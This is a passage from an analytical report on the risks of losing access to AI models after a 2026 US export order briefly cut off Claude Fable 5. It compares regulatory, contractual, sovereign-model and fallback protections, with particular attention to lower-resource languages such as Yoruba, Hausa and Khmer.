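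The extra loss is small if the next-best model stays available, as it did in June. Exam questions are easier to score than a conversation with a patient, but a two-point drop in exam scores could mean a larger or smaller drop in the quality of advice. Anthropic's records of the 18 days could help settle whether Yoruba users lost more than English users. If Yoruba users abandoned more conversations after losing Fable 5, that would be direct evidence of an unequal loss.

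### One government, several providers

A buyer who responds to the shutdown by adding a second American provider is still exposed to the same government. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after a request from the US government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*.

Suppose three American companies each supply a third of a country's Hausa services. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 3,333 when calculated by provider. It rises to 10,000, the same as for a monopoly, when calculated by government, because the US government can restrict all three companies.

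Language may matter more here than it did in the shutdown itself. In Mukherjee and colleagues' long writing task, Qwen, a Chinese model, gave at least 85% of its answers in the requested language for Spanish and other class 5 languages. In classes 0 and 1, only American models met that threshold.

This result comes from only one task and one Chinese model, and a different threshold would change it. Llama, one of the American models that passed in class 1, also has open weights, so a service that had already downloaded it could keep running its copy. Still, the result shows how language could increase exposure to a government order even where several companies compete.

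### Slower ways to lose a model

A provider can also end access by retiring a version. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* marks Claude Opus 4 as "deprecated", the usual label for a model that a provider plans to switch off, and the current table no longer lists it. In Yoruba, Opus 4 achieved 78.9% of its English score and its successor, Opus 4.1, achieved 80.3%, according to *Multilingual support*. A Yoruba service that had to switch to Opus 4.1 would probably not have got worse, but its operator would still have needed to repeat its tests.

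A newer version of a model is not always better in every language. In another edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude Sonnet 4 scores higher relative to English than Sonnet 3.7 in Hindi (95.8%, up from 94.2%) and Bengali (94.4%, up from 92.4%), but lower in Swahili (87.1%, down from 89.2%). Because these percentages are relative to English, the Swahili score itself may not have fallen. If Sonnet 4's English score was at least 2.4% higher than Sonnet 3.7's, its Swahili score was no lower. A Swahili service still had good reason to test the new version before switching, but it could delay switching only until Anthropic retired the old one.

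Fable 5's pricing also changed when it returned. Subscribers to several Anthropic plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on the model until July 7, after which they had to use separate usage credits. If those credits are charged by the token, the same text costs more in languages with a high tokenization premium, whereas a flat subscription fee is the same in every language.

Regional restrictions can outlast the order that caused them. Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that India still lacked Mythos 5 after Fable 5 returned, because Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic, however, says that the government had lifted the controls on both models, but that the company was still coordinating with it on access for foreign partners. Krishnan said that officials were testing critical software with other models, which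 he put at 60–70% as capable as Mythos. His estimate was about security work, so it doesn't measure how well a substitute would handle Hindi or Tamil.

The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks and still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Restrictions can also apply to a single person. The French AI and Digital Council gives the example of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him.

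### Rules for financial firms

European and British law already requires some firms, mainly in finance, to prepare for the loss of a supplier. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) compares these resilience rules with AI laws such as the EU's AI Act. The AI laws mostly cover safety, fairness and transparency, while the resilience rules cover whether a service can continue when a system fails. A bank's chatbot could meet every safety, fairness and transparency requirement and still leave customers without help if its provider withdrew the model.

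Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report serious incidents and keep track of their suppliers. These rules cover AI models that support financial services. European regulators also oversee the suppliers they consider critical to the sector.

In Britain, financial firms must identify their important services and decide how much disruption to each is tolerable. They must then show that they can stay within those limits in a severe but plausible scenario. If a bank decides customers can go without telephone help for two days, it needs a plan to restore that help within two days even if the model behind the helpline is unavailable for 18 days.

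Shelby argues that no single firm can see the whole risk. A bank may know that three of its services run on the same model, but not that most of its competitors' helplines do too. The sector can become fragile even when each bank's choice is reasonable.

A shortage of speakers could make the effects of a withdrawal worse. Suppose ten banks use one provider's model to answer customers in Maltese, and each plans to send calls to the same staffing agency if the model fails. The agency has enough Maltese speakers to cover two banks. Each plan works when a bank tests it alone, but if the provider withdraws the model, eight banks will have nobody to answer calls in Maltese.

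The UK's regime for critical third parties is meant to address shared risks like this. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and regulators can then supervise that supplier directly. Shelby reports that commentators expect major AI and cloud companies to be designated. The paper uses invented examples rather than a survey of firms' dependencies, so it explains why the blind spot exists but doesn't measure its size.

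Neither regime, as Shelby describes it, requires firms to test by language. A firm could do so in its general testing, but it could also rely on an average across languages. Suppose 95% of a bank's customers write in English and 5% in Somali, and its replacement model answers 98% of the English questions correctly and 70% of the Somali ones. Its overall accuracy is 96.6%, which would pass a 95% threshold even though 30% of the Somali answers are wrong.

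Monitoring may also miss the problem later. Shelby warns of "silent degradation", in which a model keeps responding on time while its answers get worse, so software that only checks whether the service is running reports no fault. The paper proposes setting limits for wrong answers as well as for downtime. To protect Somali speakers, the bank would need a separate limit for wrong answers in Somali.

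The rules also cover only the financial sector. DORA and the British regime do not protect Rwanda's community health workers or the farmers in Bihar who use FarmerChat. The services they use have only the protection that their operators can negotiate.

### What a contract can protect

DORA requires financial firms' technology contracts to include termination rights and minimum notice periods. Contracts for critical or important functions must also require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period while the customer moves away. Other organisations can ask for similar terms, though a small non-profit has far less bargaining power than a bank.

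A notice period helps only if it's longer than the time needed to find and test a replacement. Sixty days might be plenty for an English service, but it would be too short for a ministry that needed a Kinyarwanda specialist if the two Carl Mabuka found in Kigali are still booked for the year.

With a version guarantee, the provider promises to keep a named version available and unchanged until a certain date. Until then, the guarantee would protect a Swahili service from an update that made its answers worse, but the provider could still raise the price unless the contract also fixed that.

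None of these clauses would have kept Fable 5 running for foreign customers on June 12, because Anthropic could not promise to ignore an export control and the order took effect immediately. Hosting the model in the customer's own country would not have helped either. The French AI and Digital Council points out that American services can be subject to a kill switch even when their data and computers are in France.

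An exit plan is more useful in such a case because it doesn't depend on the provider's cooperation. It sets out which model or manual process will take over, who will make the change and how long it will take. Shelby adds that a fallback is a real safeguard only if the organisation has paid for it, staffed it and practised using it. For a service in a lower-resource language, the most valuable part of the plan may be a set of real questions and answers that native speakers have already checked. The operator could use this set to compare the remaining models within days and find out whether any was good enough.

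## Can national and regional models provide an independent alternative?

By mid-2026, 67 countries were backing at least one national AI project, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Some of these projects produce sovereign models, which a country builds or adapts with government backing so that it can run and govern them itself. These models protect against a sudden loss of access, because no provider can switch off a copy that someone else holds. It is less clear whether they are good enough to use. Where outside researchers have tested them, as in India and Latin America, newer general-purpose models of similar or smaller size have usually done better, even in the local languages. More than half of sovereign models also began as another developer's model, most often an American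 one.

### From buying access to training from scratch

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out a government's options in *Buy versus Build an LLM*. Some of these researchers helped build SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asia, or Apertus, a Swiss model, so they know the work first-hand but also have a stake in it.

The quickest option for a government is to pay a provider for each request. If it wants more control, it can rent a private copy of a commercial model, whose version doesn't change unexpectedly. It can also keep its records in its own database and have a commercial model answer from them, or download an open-weight model and train it further on local text. The most demanding option is to train a model from scratch, which gives the government control over the training text and the tokenizer as well as the finished model.

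The last two options differ greatly in cost. Lu and colleagues list how much chip time various models needed. For two of them, DeepSeek V3 and Olmo 3.1, the published costs work out to about $2 per chip-hour. The table uses that price to estimate the cost of three government-backed models. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Route | Chip hours | Estimated cost |
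|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-SEA-LION 9B | Adapted from Google's Gemma | 1,350 | $2,700 |
| Llama-SEA-LION v3 70B | Adapted from Meta's Llama | 76,160 | $152,000 |
| Apertus 70B | Trained from scratch | About 6 million | $12 million |

Apertus took almost 80 times as much chip time as the SEA-LION model of the same size. Adapting a model takes much less chip time because the developer starts from a base model that someone else has already trained. Meta used about 6.4 million chip hours to train its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

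These estimates cover only the final training run. Lu and colleagues cite research by Epoch AI which found that a model's total computing, including experiments, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. For Apertus, total computing would therefore cost $14 million to $48 million, excluding salaries.

When a developer adapts a model for a small language, data can easily cost more than computing. The SEA-LION team found that much local knowledge, for example about rural farming, was not online, so it had to send people to conduct interviews. Copyright owners raised their prices after several well-known lawsuits. The team also had to create tests in Lao and Khmer because no good ones existed. A team that trained a model from scratch would face the same expenses and a much larger bill for chips.

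### Five projects

| Project | Languages | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | Southeast Asian languages, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao | 27 billion (version 4) | Foreign open-weight models in versions 2 and 3 |
| LatamGPT (Chile and partners) | Mainly Spanish and Portuguese | 70 billion | Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 22 Indian languages | 105 billion | None |
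| Falcon H1 Arabic (United Arab Emirates) | Arabic | Up to 34 billion | The country's own Falcon H1 |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Many, including some that other developers neglect | 70 billion | None |

A national or regional model adds a real option only if it is good enough for some task in its language and its users can keep it if a foreign supplier leaves. The fairest measure of quality is a comparison with the best models available at the time, but developers often compare their models with older rivals. Lu and colleagues warn that a government's model also has to compete with commercial ones for people's attention and trust, and that the money spent on it is largely wasted if few people choose it.

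### Adapting a foreign model: SEA-LION and LatamGPT

SEA-LION began as an independent model but later came to rely on other developers' models. In late 2023, the team released its first two small models, which it had trained from scratch partly because Meta's original Llama licence did not permit commercial use. By the time of version 2, other developers had published models with freer licences, and the leading models had grown too large for the team to match with the text it could legally use. The team therefore trained existing models further on Southeast Asian text, first at 8 billion parameters and then at 70 billion. Version 4 went back down to 27 billion because users in the region found larger models too expensive to run.

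Partners in Thailand and Indonesia helped collect data and train models, and developers in the region have since made local versions. However, Lu and colleagues do not report user numbers or compare scores with frontier models of the same date. A Cambodian clinic can download SEA-LION and keep it whatever happens to the supplier, but it would have to test the model in Khmer itself to find out whether the answers were good enough.

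LatamGPT has had more outside scrutiny. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinated more than sixty institutions, which trained Llama 3.1 further on about 230 billion words of regional text. CENIA published the weights in June 2026 without test scores, so vgaraujov, a language-model researcher, tested the model. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* compares it in Spanish with Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 and two newer open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

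| Test | LatamGPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional knowledge) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (regional knowledge) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

vgaraujov credits the regional text for LatamGPT's first place on CHOCLO, which asks about things like Chilean dishes and Peruvian traditions. But Llama came second without that text. LatamGPT beat Gemma by 8.2 points and Llama by only 1.9, so most of its lead over Gemma probably came from Meta's training. CENIA also released both regional tests, and CHOCLO may favour the kind of facts that its partners collected. On Trueque, whose questions people had reviewed, Gemma won easily with less than half as many parameters.

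The extra training may also have weakened some of the model's existing skills. LatamGPT scored almost 16 points lower than Llama on exam questions, although both started from the same weights. Training a finished model on new text can cause it to lose skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. vgaraujov suspects this happened to LatamGPT but can't confirm it, because CENIA has not released the version of the model between its two stages of training.

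LatamGPT shows little sign of wide use so far. In late July 2026 the download counter on Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page stood at 891, though this excludes people using copies hosted elsewhere. Spanish speakers already have many adequate models, and an organisation that wants to run one itself would do better with Gemma 4 for most purposes. LatamGPT could add more in Quechua or Guaraní. According to vgaraujov, the training text includes Indigenous languages, but IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* describes adding them as a future plan. All of vgaraujov's tests were in Spanish.

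### Training from scratch: Sarvam, Falcon and Apertus

Sarvam AI is by far the best-funded company working on Indian languages. In 2026, it raised $345 million of the $399 million that investors put into such start-ups (Das, 2026, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*). It trained Sarvam 105B and the smaller Sarvam 30B in India, on computers the government provided.

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* compares Sarvam 105B with DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. All four date from the first half of 2025, and Sarvam calls them previous-generation models. The company also reports that Sarvam 105B won 90% of comparisons with other models in Indian languages. Sarvam designed that test, translating 110 English prompts into 22 languages. Google's Gemini 3 judged the answers, using reference answers from Claude Opus 4.

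An outside evaluation was less favorable. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model a score of 18 for general ability in April, behind four open-weight models of similar size. The best of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, scored 33.

Two tests in Indian languages gave similar results, although general ability could be a poor guide to ability in Hindi or Tamil. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tests how well models turn questions into database queries. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) tests factual knowledge and compares Sarvam 30B with Google's Gemma 4 31B, a general model of about the same size.

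| Test and language | Sarvam model | Score | Rival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, English | 105B | 20.0 | GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.2 |
| Database queries, average of five Indian languages | 105B | 13.0 | GPT-5.4 Mini | 48.1 |
| Factual questions, Hindi | 30B | 38.6 | Gemma 4 31B | 66.9 |
| Factual questions, Tamil | 30B | 33.2 | Gemma 4 31B | 56.9 |

On database queries, Sarvam scored 7.0 points lower in the Indian languages than in English, and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 6.1 points lower. Although the gaps were similar, Sarvam was much less accurate. It got only one query in five right even in English, so its drop was 35% of its English score, compared with 11% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

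The factual test may be biased because another Google model, Gemma 3, marked the answers. That is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 20 points, and Gemma also did well in a test whose multiple-choice questions needed no AI judge. For *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 578 questions about implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Gemma 4 31B did best of five models, ahead of Sarvam 105B, although it has less than a third as many parameters and no special training for India. None of the five understood that a Tamil mother who tells departing guests to wet their hands and go is inviting them to stay and eat. Sarvam took it as advice about hygiene. The 128-token limit on answers may have disadvantaged models that reason at length.

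Sarvam may have more to offer in India's smaller languages. According to the company, its tokenizer needs far fewer tokens than other open-source ones for Odia, Santali and Manipuri. OpenAI's newer tokenizer brought no saving in Manipuri, so Sarvam's could make a real difference to cost. Neither *VakyArth* nor *IndicDBBench* covers these three languages. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Indian companies publish results on different tests with little overlap, so buyers can't easily fill the gap from developers' own reports. A comparison with Gemma 4 in Santali would be more useful for judging Sarvam's value than another one in Hindi.

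People use Sarvam's models. Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* reports that Maharashtra is giving 2,500 officials access to Indus, the company's assistant, to draft notes and translate documents in languages including Marathi. Outlook Business' *Sarvam Launches Indus Chat App as Interface for its AI Models* reports that Indus opened with a waiting list because demand could exceed the computing capacity available in India. Sarvam is therefore a usable option that India controls for office work in the more widely spoken Indian languages, though probably not the best option that India could run on its own machines.

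Falcon H1 Arabic comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi. Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* reports the institute's claim that the largest version beat Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on a public Arabic leaderboard. That is a good result for a model half their size. But Falcon H1 Arabic came out in January 2026 and the other two in late 2024, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with the frontier models of its own time.

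The government has built Falcon H1 into TAMM, an app for public services, so the model could reach many people. Middle East AI News doesn't report how many use it. Like Sarvam 105B and Apertus, Falcon H1 Arabic doesn't rely on a foreign base model, because the institute trained its own. Many other suppliers offer Arabic models, though, so the country mainly gains control.

Switzerland decided to build Apertus after the launch of Alps, a public supercomputer with about 11,000 Nvidia chips. The team used only public web data and filtered it to respect its owners' rights. They aimed to stay close to the best open models while doing well in under-represented languages. Lu and colleagues, who include members of the team, report that Apertus led in many individual languages, but they don't name the other models or give scores.

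The best evidence for Apertus comes from Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton. CNAS reports that the canton trained the model further to translate confidential documents, and that it then outperformed Meta's Llama Scout. Llama Scout is not a strong rival, and Gemma or Qwen would have been a harder test. Even so, the canton has a useful model that nobody can withdraw. Lu and colleagues advise governments not to compete in fields such as translation, where a few companies dominate, but Ticino had reason to because it would rather not send confidential papers to an outside provider.

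### How many sovereign models start from foreign ones?

CNAS keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's compilers, breaks down the figures for January 2026. Of 139 projects, 50 concerned language models, and 40 of those disclosed how they built them. Seventeen trained models from scratch, 19 adapted open-weight models and 4 did both.

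The 23 projects that used a base model account for 36 uses in total, since some used several models. Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of these uses, France's Mistral for 7, Google's Gemma for 6, Alibaba's Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's speech model Whisper for 3. Treated as a market, the uses have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,440 by provider. The same index averaged 4,138 for chatbot visits in Momentic's 12 non-English countries, so governments spread their choices more widely than consumers do. Grouping the uses by the provider's home country raises the index to about 4,660, because American models account for almost two-thirds of them.

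CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* updates the count to June 2026, when the index had grown to 184 projects. About 63 of these concerned models, and 21 of those trained a model from scratch. Llama appears in 14 of the 25 projects that disclose a base model. This can't be compared directly with January's 14 out of 36, which counted uses instead of projects. CNAS's commentary on the same data puts the from-scratch share at about 40%, although 21 out of 63 is a third. The higher figure may include projects that both train from scratch and build on an existing model.

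Counterpoint Research's *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026), which covers more than 80 countries, found that 56% of 170 sovereign models were adaptations, according to Middle East AI News. That is close to the 58% in CNAS's January data, where 23 of the 40 projects that disclosed their approach used an existing base. The agreement is reassuring, but Counterpoint counts models while CNAS counts projects, and they define "sovereign" differently.

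Counterpoint found that 59% of sovereign models in Western Europe are original, while nearly 80% of those in Africa and Central Asia are adaptations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index*. The regions with the most poorly served languages therefore rely most on other countries' models.

### What a downloaded model protects against

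When a service runs its own copy of Llama, Meta can't change, reprice or withdraw that copy, and an order like the one that shut down Claude Fable 5 in June would not have stopped it. This is a large benefit for a helpline that must avoid sudden interruptions, even if the model came from abroad.

vgaraujov argues in *Local Knowledge at a Price* that an adapted model inherits the capability limits of its base model. Local text can add facts about a region, but it can't easily make a 2024 model reason like a 2026 model. Two countries that adapt the same base model may also inherit some of the same mistakes.

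A model built on existing weights also inherits their licence terms. Featherless' *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026) lists LatamGPT under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, so a ministry that builds on the Chilean model has to follow Meta's terms. Sarvam's models carry the Apache licence, which allows almost any use.

Training from scratch removes these ties but not the need for chips. South Korea's SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, on more than a thousand Nvidia chips. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's index, and *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research’s Sovereign AI LLM Index* (Einstein, 2026) gives the company a much higher share among sovereign models. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China without American technology.

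How quickly a cutoff would affect a country depends on whether it owns its computing hardware. If a ministry runs its model in an American company's cloud, a government order against the cloud provider could stop the model about as quickly as an order against the model itself. If the ministry owns its chips, they will keep working after an export ban, and the ministry will run short of computing power gradually as the chips wear out or demand grows. Access Partnership's *Launch of the first open large language model for Latin America* raises questions about the long-term independence of LatamGPT, which relies on cloud services that helped it launch faster.

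### Where will the next base model come from?

A downloaded model remains usable, but it goes out of date, and no company has to publish a successor. Meta and Alibaba, whose models together accounted for more than half of the base-model uses in CNAS's January data, were becoming less open by May 2026, according to Consensus Drift. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had said that the company's new model, Muse Spark, was not suitable for open release in its current form, after safety reviews found that the model posed high risks in biology and chemistry before Meta added safeguards. Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach to Qwen.

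Other suppliers of open-weight models remain, including Google, Mistral and OpenAI. The American company Thinking Machines released one in November 2026, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are also important sources. On November 16, Sarvam AI launched Token Factory, a service that runs open-weight models on chips in India. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that six of the service's eight models are Chinese, including one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and only one is Sarvam's own.

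Many Indians were dismayed, because Sarvam has received a good deal of public money to build an Indian alternative. Bordoloi defends the service as a way to pay for research. A day after the launch, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that foreign models could turn India into a digital colony (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). Sarvam's service avoids part of that danger by running the models in India, but its customers will get a better DeepSeek model only if DeepSeek publishes one.

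Developers working in a small language have fewer usable base models than the number of open-weight suppliers suggests. When the SEA-LION team looked for a base model, it found that many of those available had been trained on too little Khmer, Burmese or Lao. A poor tokenizer can rule out others. Mistral's is so inefficient in Khmer that a Cambodian developer who lost access to future Gemma models could not simply switch to Mistral. Khmer may have as few usable base models as usable finished ones.

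Sovereign projects could become suppliers to other countries. By January, 43 of the 50 language-model projects had released their weights or announced plans to. The Apertus team wanted countries with fewer resources to reuse parts of its work. A Swiss model that covers many languages might be more valuable to those countries than to Switzerland, where people already have good models in German, French and Italian.

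### Is training from scratch worth the money?

Supporters see national and regional models as insurance, and CNAS reports that more countries are training their own because they fear that foreign providers might cut them off. If every leading company stopped publishing weights, a country with experienced staff could carry on, while one that had only bought access would start from nothing. Lu and colleagues call this lack of experience "capability debt", because people learn to train large models mainly by doing it, and money can't quickly make up for lost years. A developer that owns the whole process can also choose a tokenizer that suits its languages and exclude text whose owners object.

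National models are worth less as insurance against losing access to foreign ones than it first appears, because open-weight models that a country has already downloaded will keep working. If new ones were no longer available, services would fall behind gradually instead of stopping. The country would have time to respond, although one with no trained engineers might need all of that time.

Training a model from scratch is also expensive protection if the resulting model is weak. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models in CNAS's index have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reports that Sarvam AI intends to catch up by building a model with more than a trillion parameters. Germany's Aleph Alpha moved from foundation models into consulting after it failed to keep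 pace, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*.

Lu and colleagues, who build such models themselves, conclude that adapting an open model is often more practical than full training where money or expertise is short. Training Apertus took almost 80 times as much chip time as SEA-LION's 70-billion-parameter adaptation, and a team that adapts models can switch to a better base whenever one appears. Lu and colleagues also suggest small pilot projects and national test sets, which cost far less than a complete model, to keep open the option of training from scratch later.

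vgaraujov goes further and asks whether Latin America needs its own model at all. A new open-weight model can overtake LatamGPT within months, but a good collection of regional text stays useful. Developers can train any future model on it or let an existing model look up facts in it. They can also use regional questions and answers to test models before they buy.

The argument is stronger still for languages with little text, yet governments put most of their effort into infrastructure such as data centres. Infrastructure accounted for 80% of new projects in CNAS's index in the first half of 2026, and data for 5%. Ghana, for example, launched one of sub-Saharan Africa's first two computing projects in the index. Moore and colleagues had found no model reliable enough to translate Ghana's languages at scale, and more chips will not help much without more text to train on. If Ghana published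 new text and tests in its languages, Google and OpenAI could use them too. Speakers would probably get better models, but some of the best might still belong to these foreign companies.

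## Can a fallback model replace real diversification?

A fallback model takes over when the main model is unavailable or unreliable, and it can keep a service running through a short outage. Diversification means regularly using several adequate and largely independent models. A fallback can substitute for diversification only if it is good enough for the work. Many models are good enough in English, but in a lower-resource language the fallback may make so many more mistakes than the main model that users would be better off waiting for a person.

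### How a service switches models

Suppose a health helpline in Hausa uses one company's model and keeps another company's in reserve. Its messages pass through a gateway, a program that can send them to either company. If the main model stops working, the switch, which engineers call failover, has five steps:

1. Detect the fault. The gateway receives an error message or a refusal, or gets no reply within a set time.
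2. Route the request. The gateway sends the caller's message to the next model on its list.
3. Adapt the prompt. Companies use different message formats, so the gateway converts the request and attaches the earlier conversation. The helpline's instructions may also need different wording for the new model.
4. Check the answer. Software or a member of staff checks that the answer is in Hausa and safe to send.
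5. Return to the main model. The gateway sends the main model a few test requests and, if they succeed, gives it new conversations again.

*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested what happens if the gateway leaves out the earlier conversation. Pandey and Singh built 150 conversations in which a user mentions a fact, such as liking Thai food, and asks about it several turns later. At that point they cut off OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and switched to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over five runs, Claude gave the right fact in 744 of 750 cases when it received the whole conversation, and in none when it received only the last message.

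Pandey and Singh, who work for the gateway maker Metriqual, describe dropping the conversation as the industry's standard practice. That seems exaggerated because, by their own account, every request in OpenAI's format includes the whole conversation, and a rival gateway forwards the identical request when a provider fails.

Language can make switching to a fallback model harder. The number of tokens in the same Khmer text differs widely between companies' models, so a conversation that fits in the main model's context window may be too long for the fallback's.

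### What each kind of fallback protects against

An operator can choose from at least six kinds of fallback, and they don't all protect against the same events.

| Fallback | Outage at the main provider | Main provider ends the service | Order from the main provider's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Only if the fault spares the older model | No | Only if the order leaves it out |
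| Second provider | Yes, unless both use the same cloud | Yes | Only if it is under another government |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the operator's own machines |
| National model | Yes, on separate machines | Yes | Yes, on machines the country controls |
| Translation through English | Depends on who supplies the translator and the model | Depends on the same suppliers | Depends on the same suppliers |
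| Staff or recorded answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An older model from the same provider is the easiest fallback to add, because it uses the same contract and message format. It would have been enough in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 but kept its older models running. But quality can drop more in some languages than in others, and Anthropic advises customers to test the languages they need.

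The other kinds of model protect against more risks but can be much weaker. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate. Native speakers wrote the questions in Nigerian languages and then translated them into English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

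| Model | English | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Qwen3 235B (open-weight) | 18 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| N-ATLaS 8B (adapted to Nigerian languages) | 15 | 12 | 6 | 8 |

If GPT-5.6 were the main model, Claude would be an equally good fallback in Yoruba but a weaker one in Hausa. Switching to Qwen3 would lose more than two-thirds of the correct answers in each of the three Nigerian languages. N-ATLaS was also far behind GPT-5.6, but it did slightly better than Qwen3 in Hausa and Yoruba with about a thirtieth as many parameters, so adaptation may have helped. N-ATLaS is a version of Meta's Llama 3, so it would add less independence to a service that already ran on Llama.

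All the scores are low because the models had to recall the figures from memory, and even the best got fewer than a third right. A service that gave its model the official tables would probably do much better. Claude Opus 5 marked the answers, including its own.

If its model fails, a helpline could play recorded answers to common questions and save the other questions for staff, neither of which requires a model. *Implement graceful degradation*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a similar approach for ordinary software, in which a service with a broken database keeps reading from copies and queues new entries. Nobody seems to have measured how well the helpline approach works in a lower-resource language.

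### Translation through English

A model that is poor at Yoruba may still be good at English, so an operator can translate the question into English, have the model answer it and translate the answer back. Somide recommends this mainly for languages in which no adequate model exists.

*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on multiple-choice exam questions in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V3.1 both to translate and to answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the languages.

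| Language | Asked directly | Translated into English first | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | 86.4 | 86.8 | +0.4 |
| Bengali | 79.9 | 83.0 | +3.1 |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 | +7.5 |
| Sinhala | 72.0 | 80.0 | +8.0 |
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 61.6 | +22.6 |

Translation helped most where the model was weakest, but the model still scored 25 points lower in Yoruba than in Spanish. Translation also made some correct answers wrong. In Yoruba, the model got 33.8% of the questions right only with translation and 11.2% right only without it.

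The biggest jump was in Korean, from 36.1% to 84.8%, but it is probably misleading. Another way of prompting in Korean scored 77.6% in the same study, so the 36.1% seems to come from a fault in the set-up rather than weak ability in Korean.

The test probably overstates how well translation works, because the exam questions were originally in English and translating them back can restore wording that the model saw in training. For tasks rooted in a local culture, translation can lower scores. In *CulturALL* (2026), English versions of the prompts scored 36.4%, about 8% below the originals.

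Translation also can't supply facts that a model never learned. Afolabi and colleagues let models answer Yoruba questions in English, and average accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. They conclude that the models hadn't learned the facts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 got 18 questions right in English and 5 in Yoruba. It had evidently learned some of the facts but had trouble with the Yoruba questions, which the researchers left untranslated.

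Mistakes can enter at each step of the chain. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question in Malay about what Malays eat first when they break the Ramadan fast. The model answered "dates" in English, and the last step translated this as *tarikh*, a calendar date. When that step also received the earlier material, including the original question, it produced *kurma*, the fruit.

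Passing on this material gave significantly better results in 18 of 30 comparisons, and most of the benefit came from the original question. An operator can add it at little cost, but this doesn't solve the larger problem that weak models, which most need help from English, also translate badly. An AI judge rated 65% of GPT-4o mini's translations into English as faithful, compared with 40% for Llama 3.1 8B and 27% for Mistral 7B. Many of the faults were formatting errors, such as a missing question or repeated answer options.

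The choice of translator determines how independent the fallback is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) reports that the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected 17.9% of false claims in Romanian and 50.5% after translation into English. In Greek, its score rose from 24.7% to 64.2% with translation. On a different set of claims in English, it scored 80%. GPT-4o mini did the translating, so a service that copied this design would still depend on OpenAI.

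An operator can avoid this by also running the translator. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) translated exam questions from African languages with NLLB-200, an open-weight translation model from Meta. The accuracy of eight small open-weight models rose by nine points on average but remained far below their English scores.

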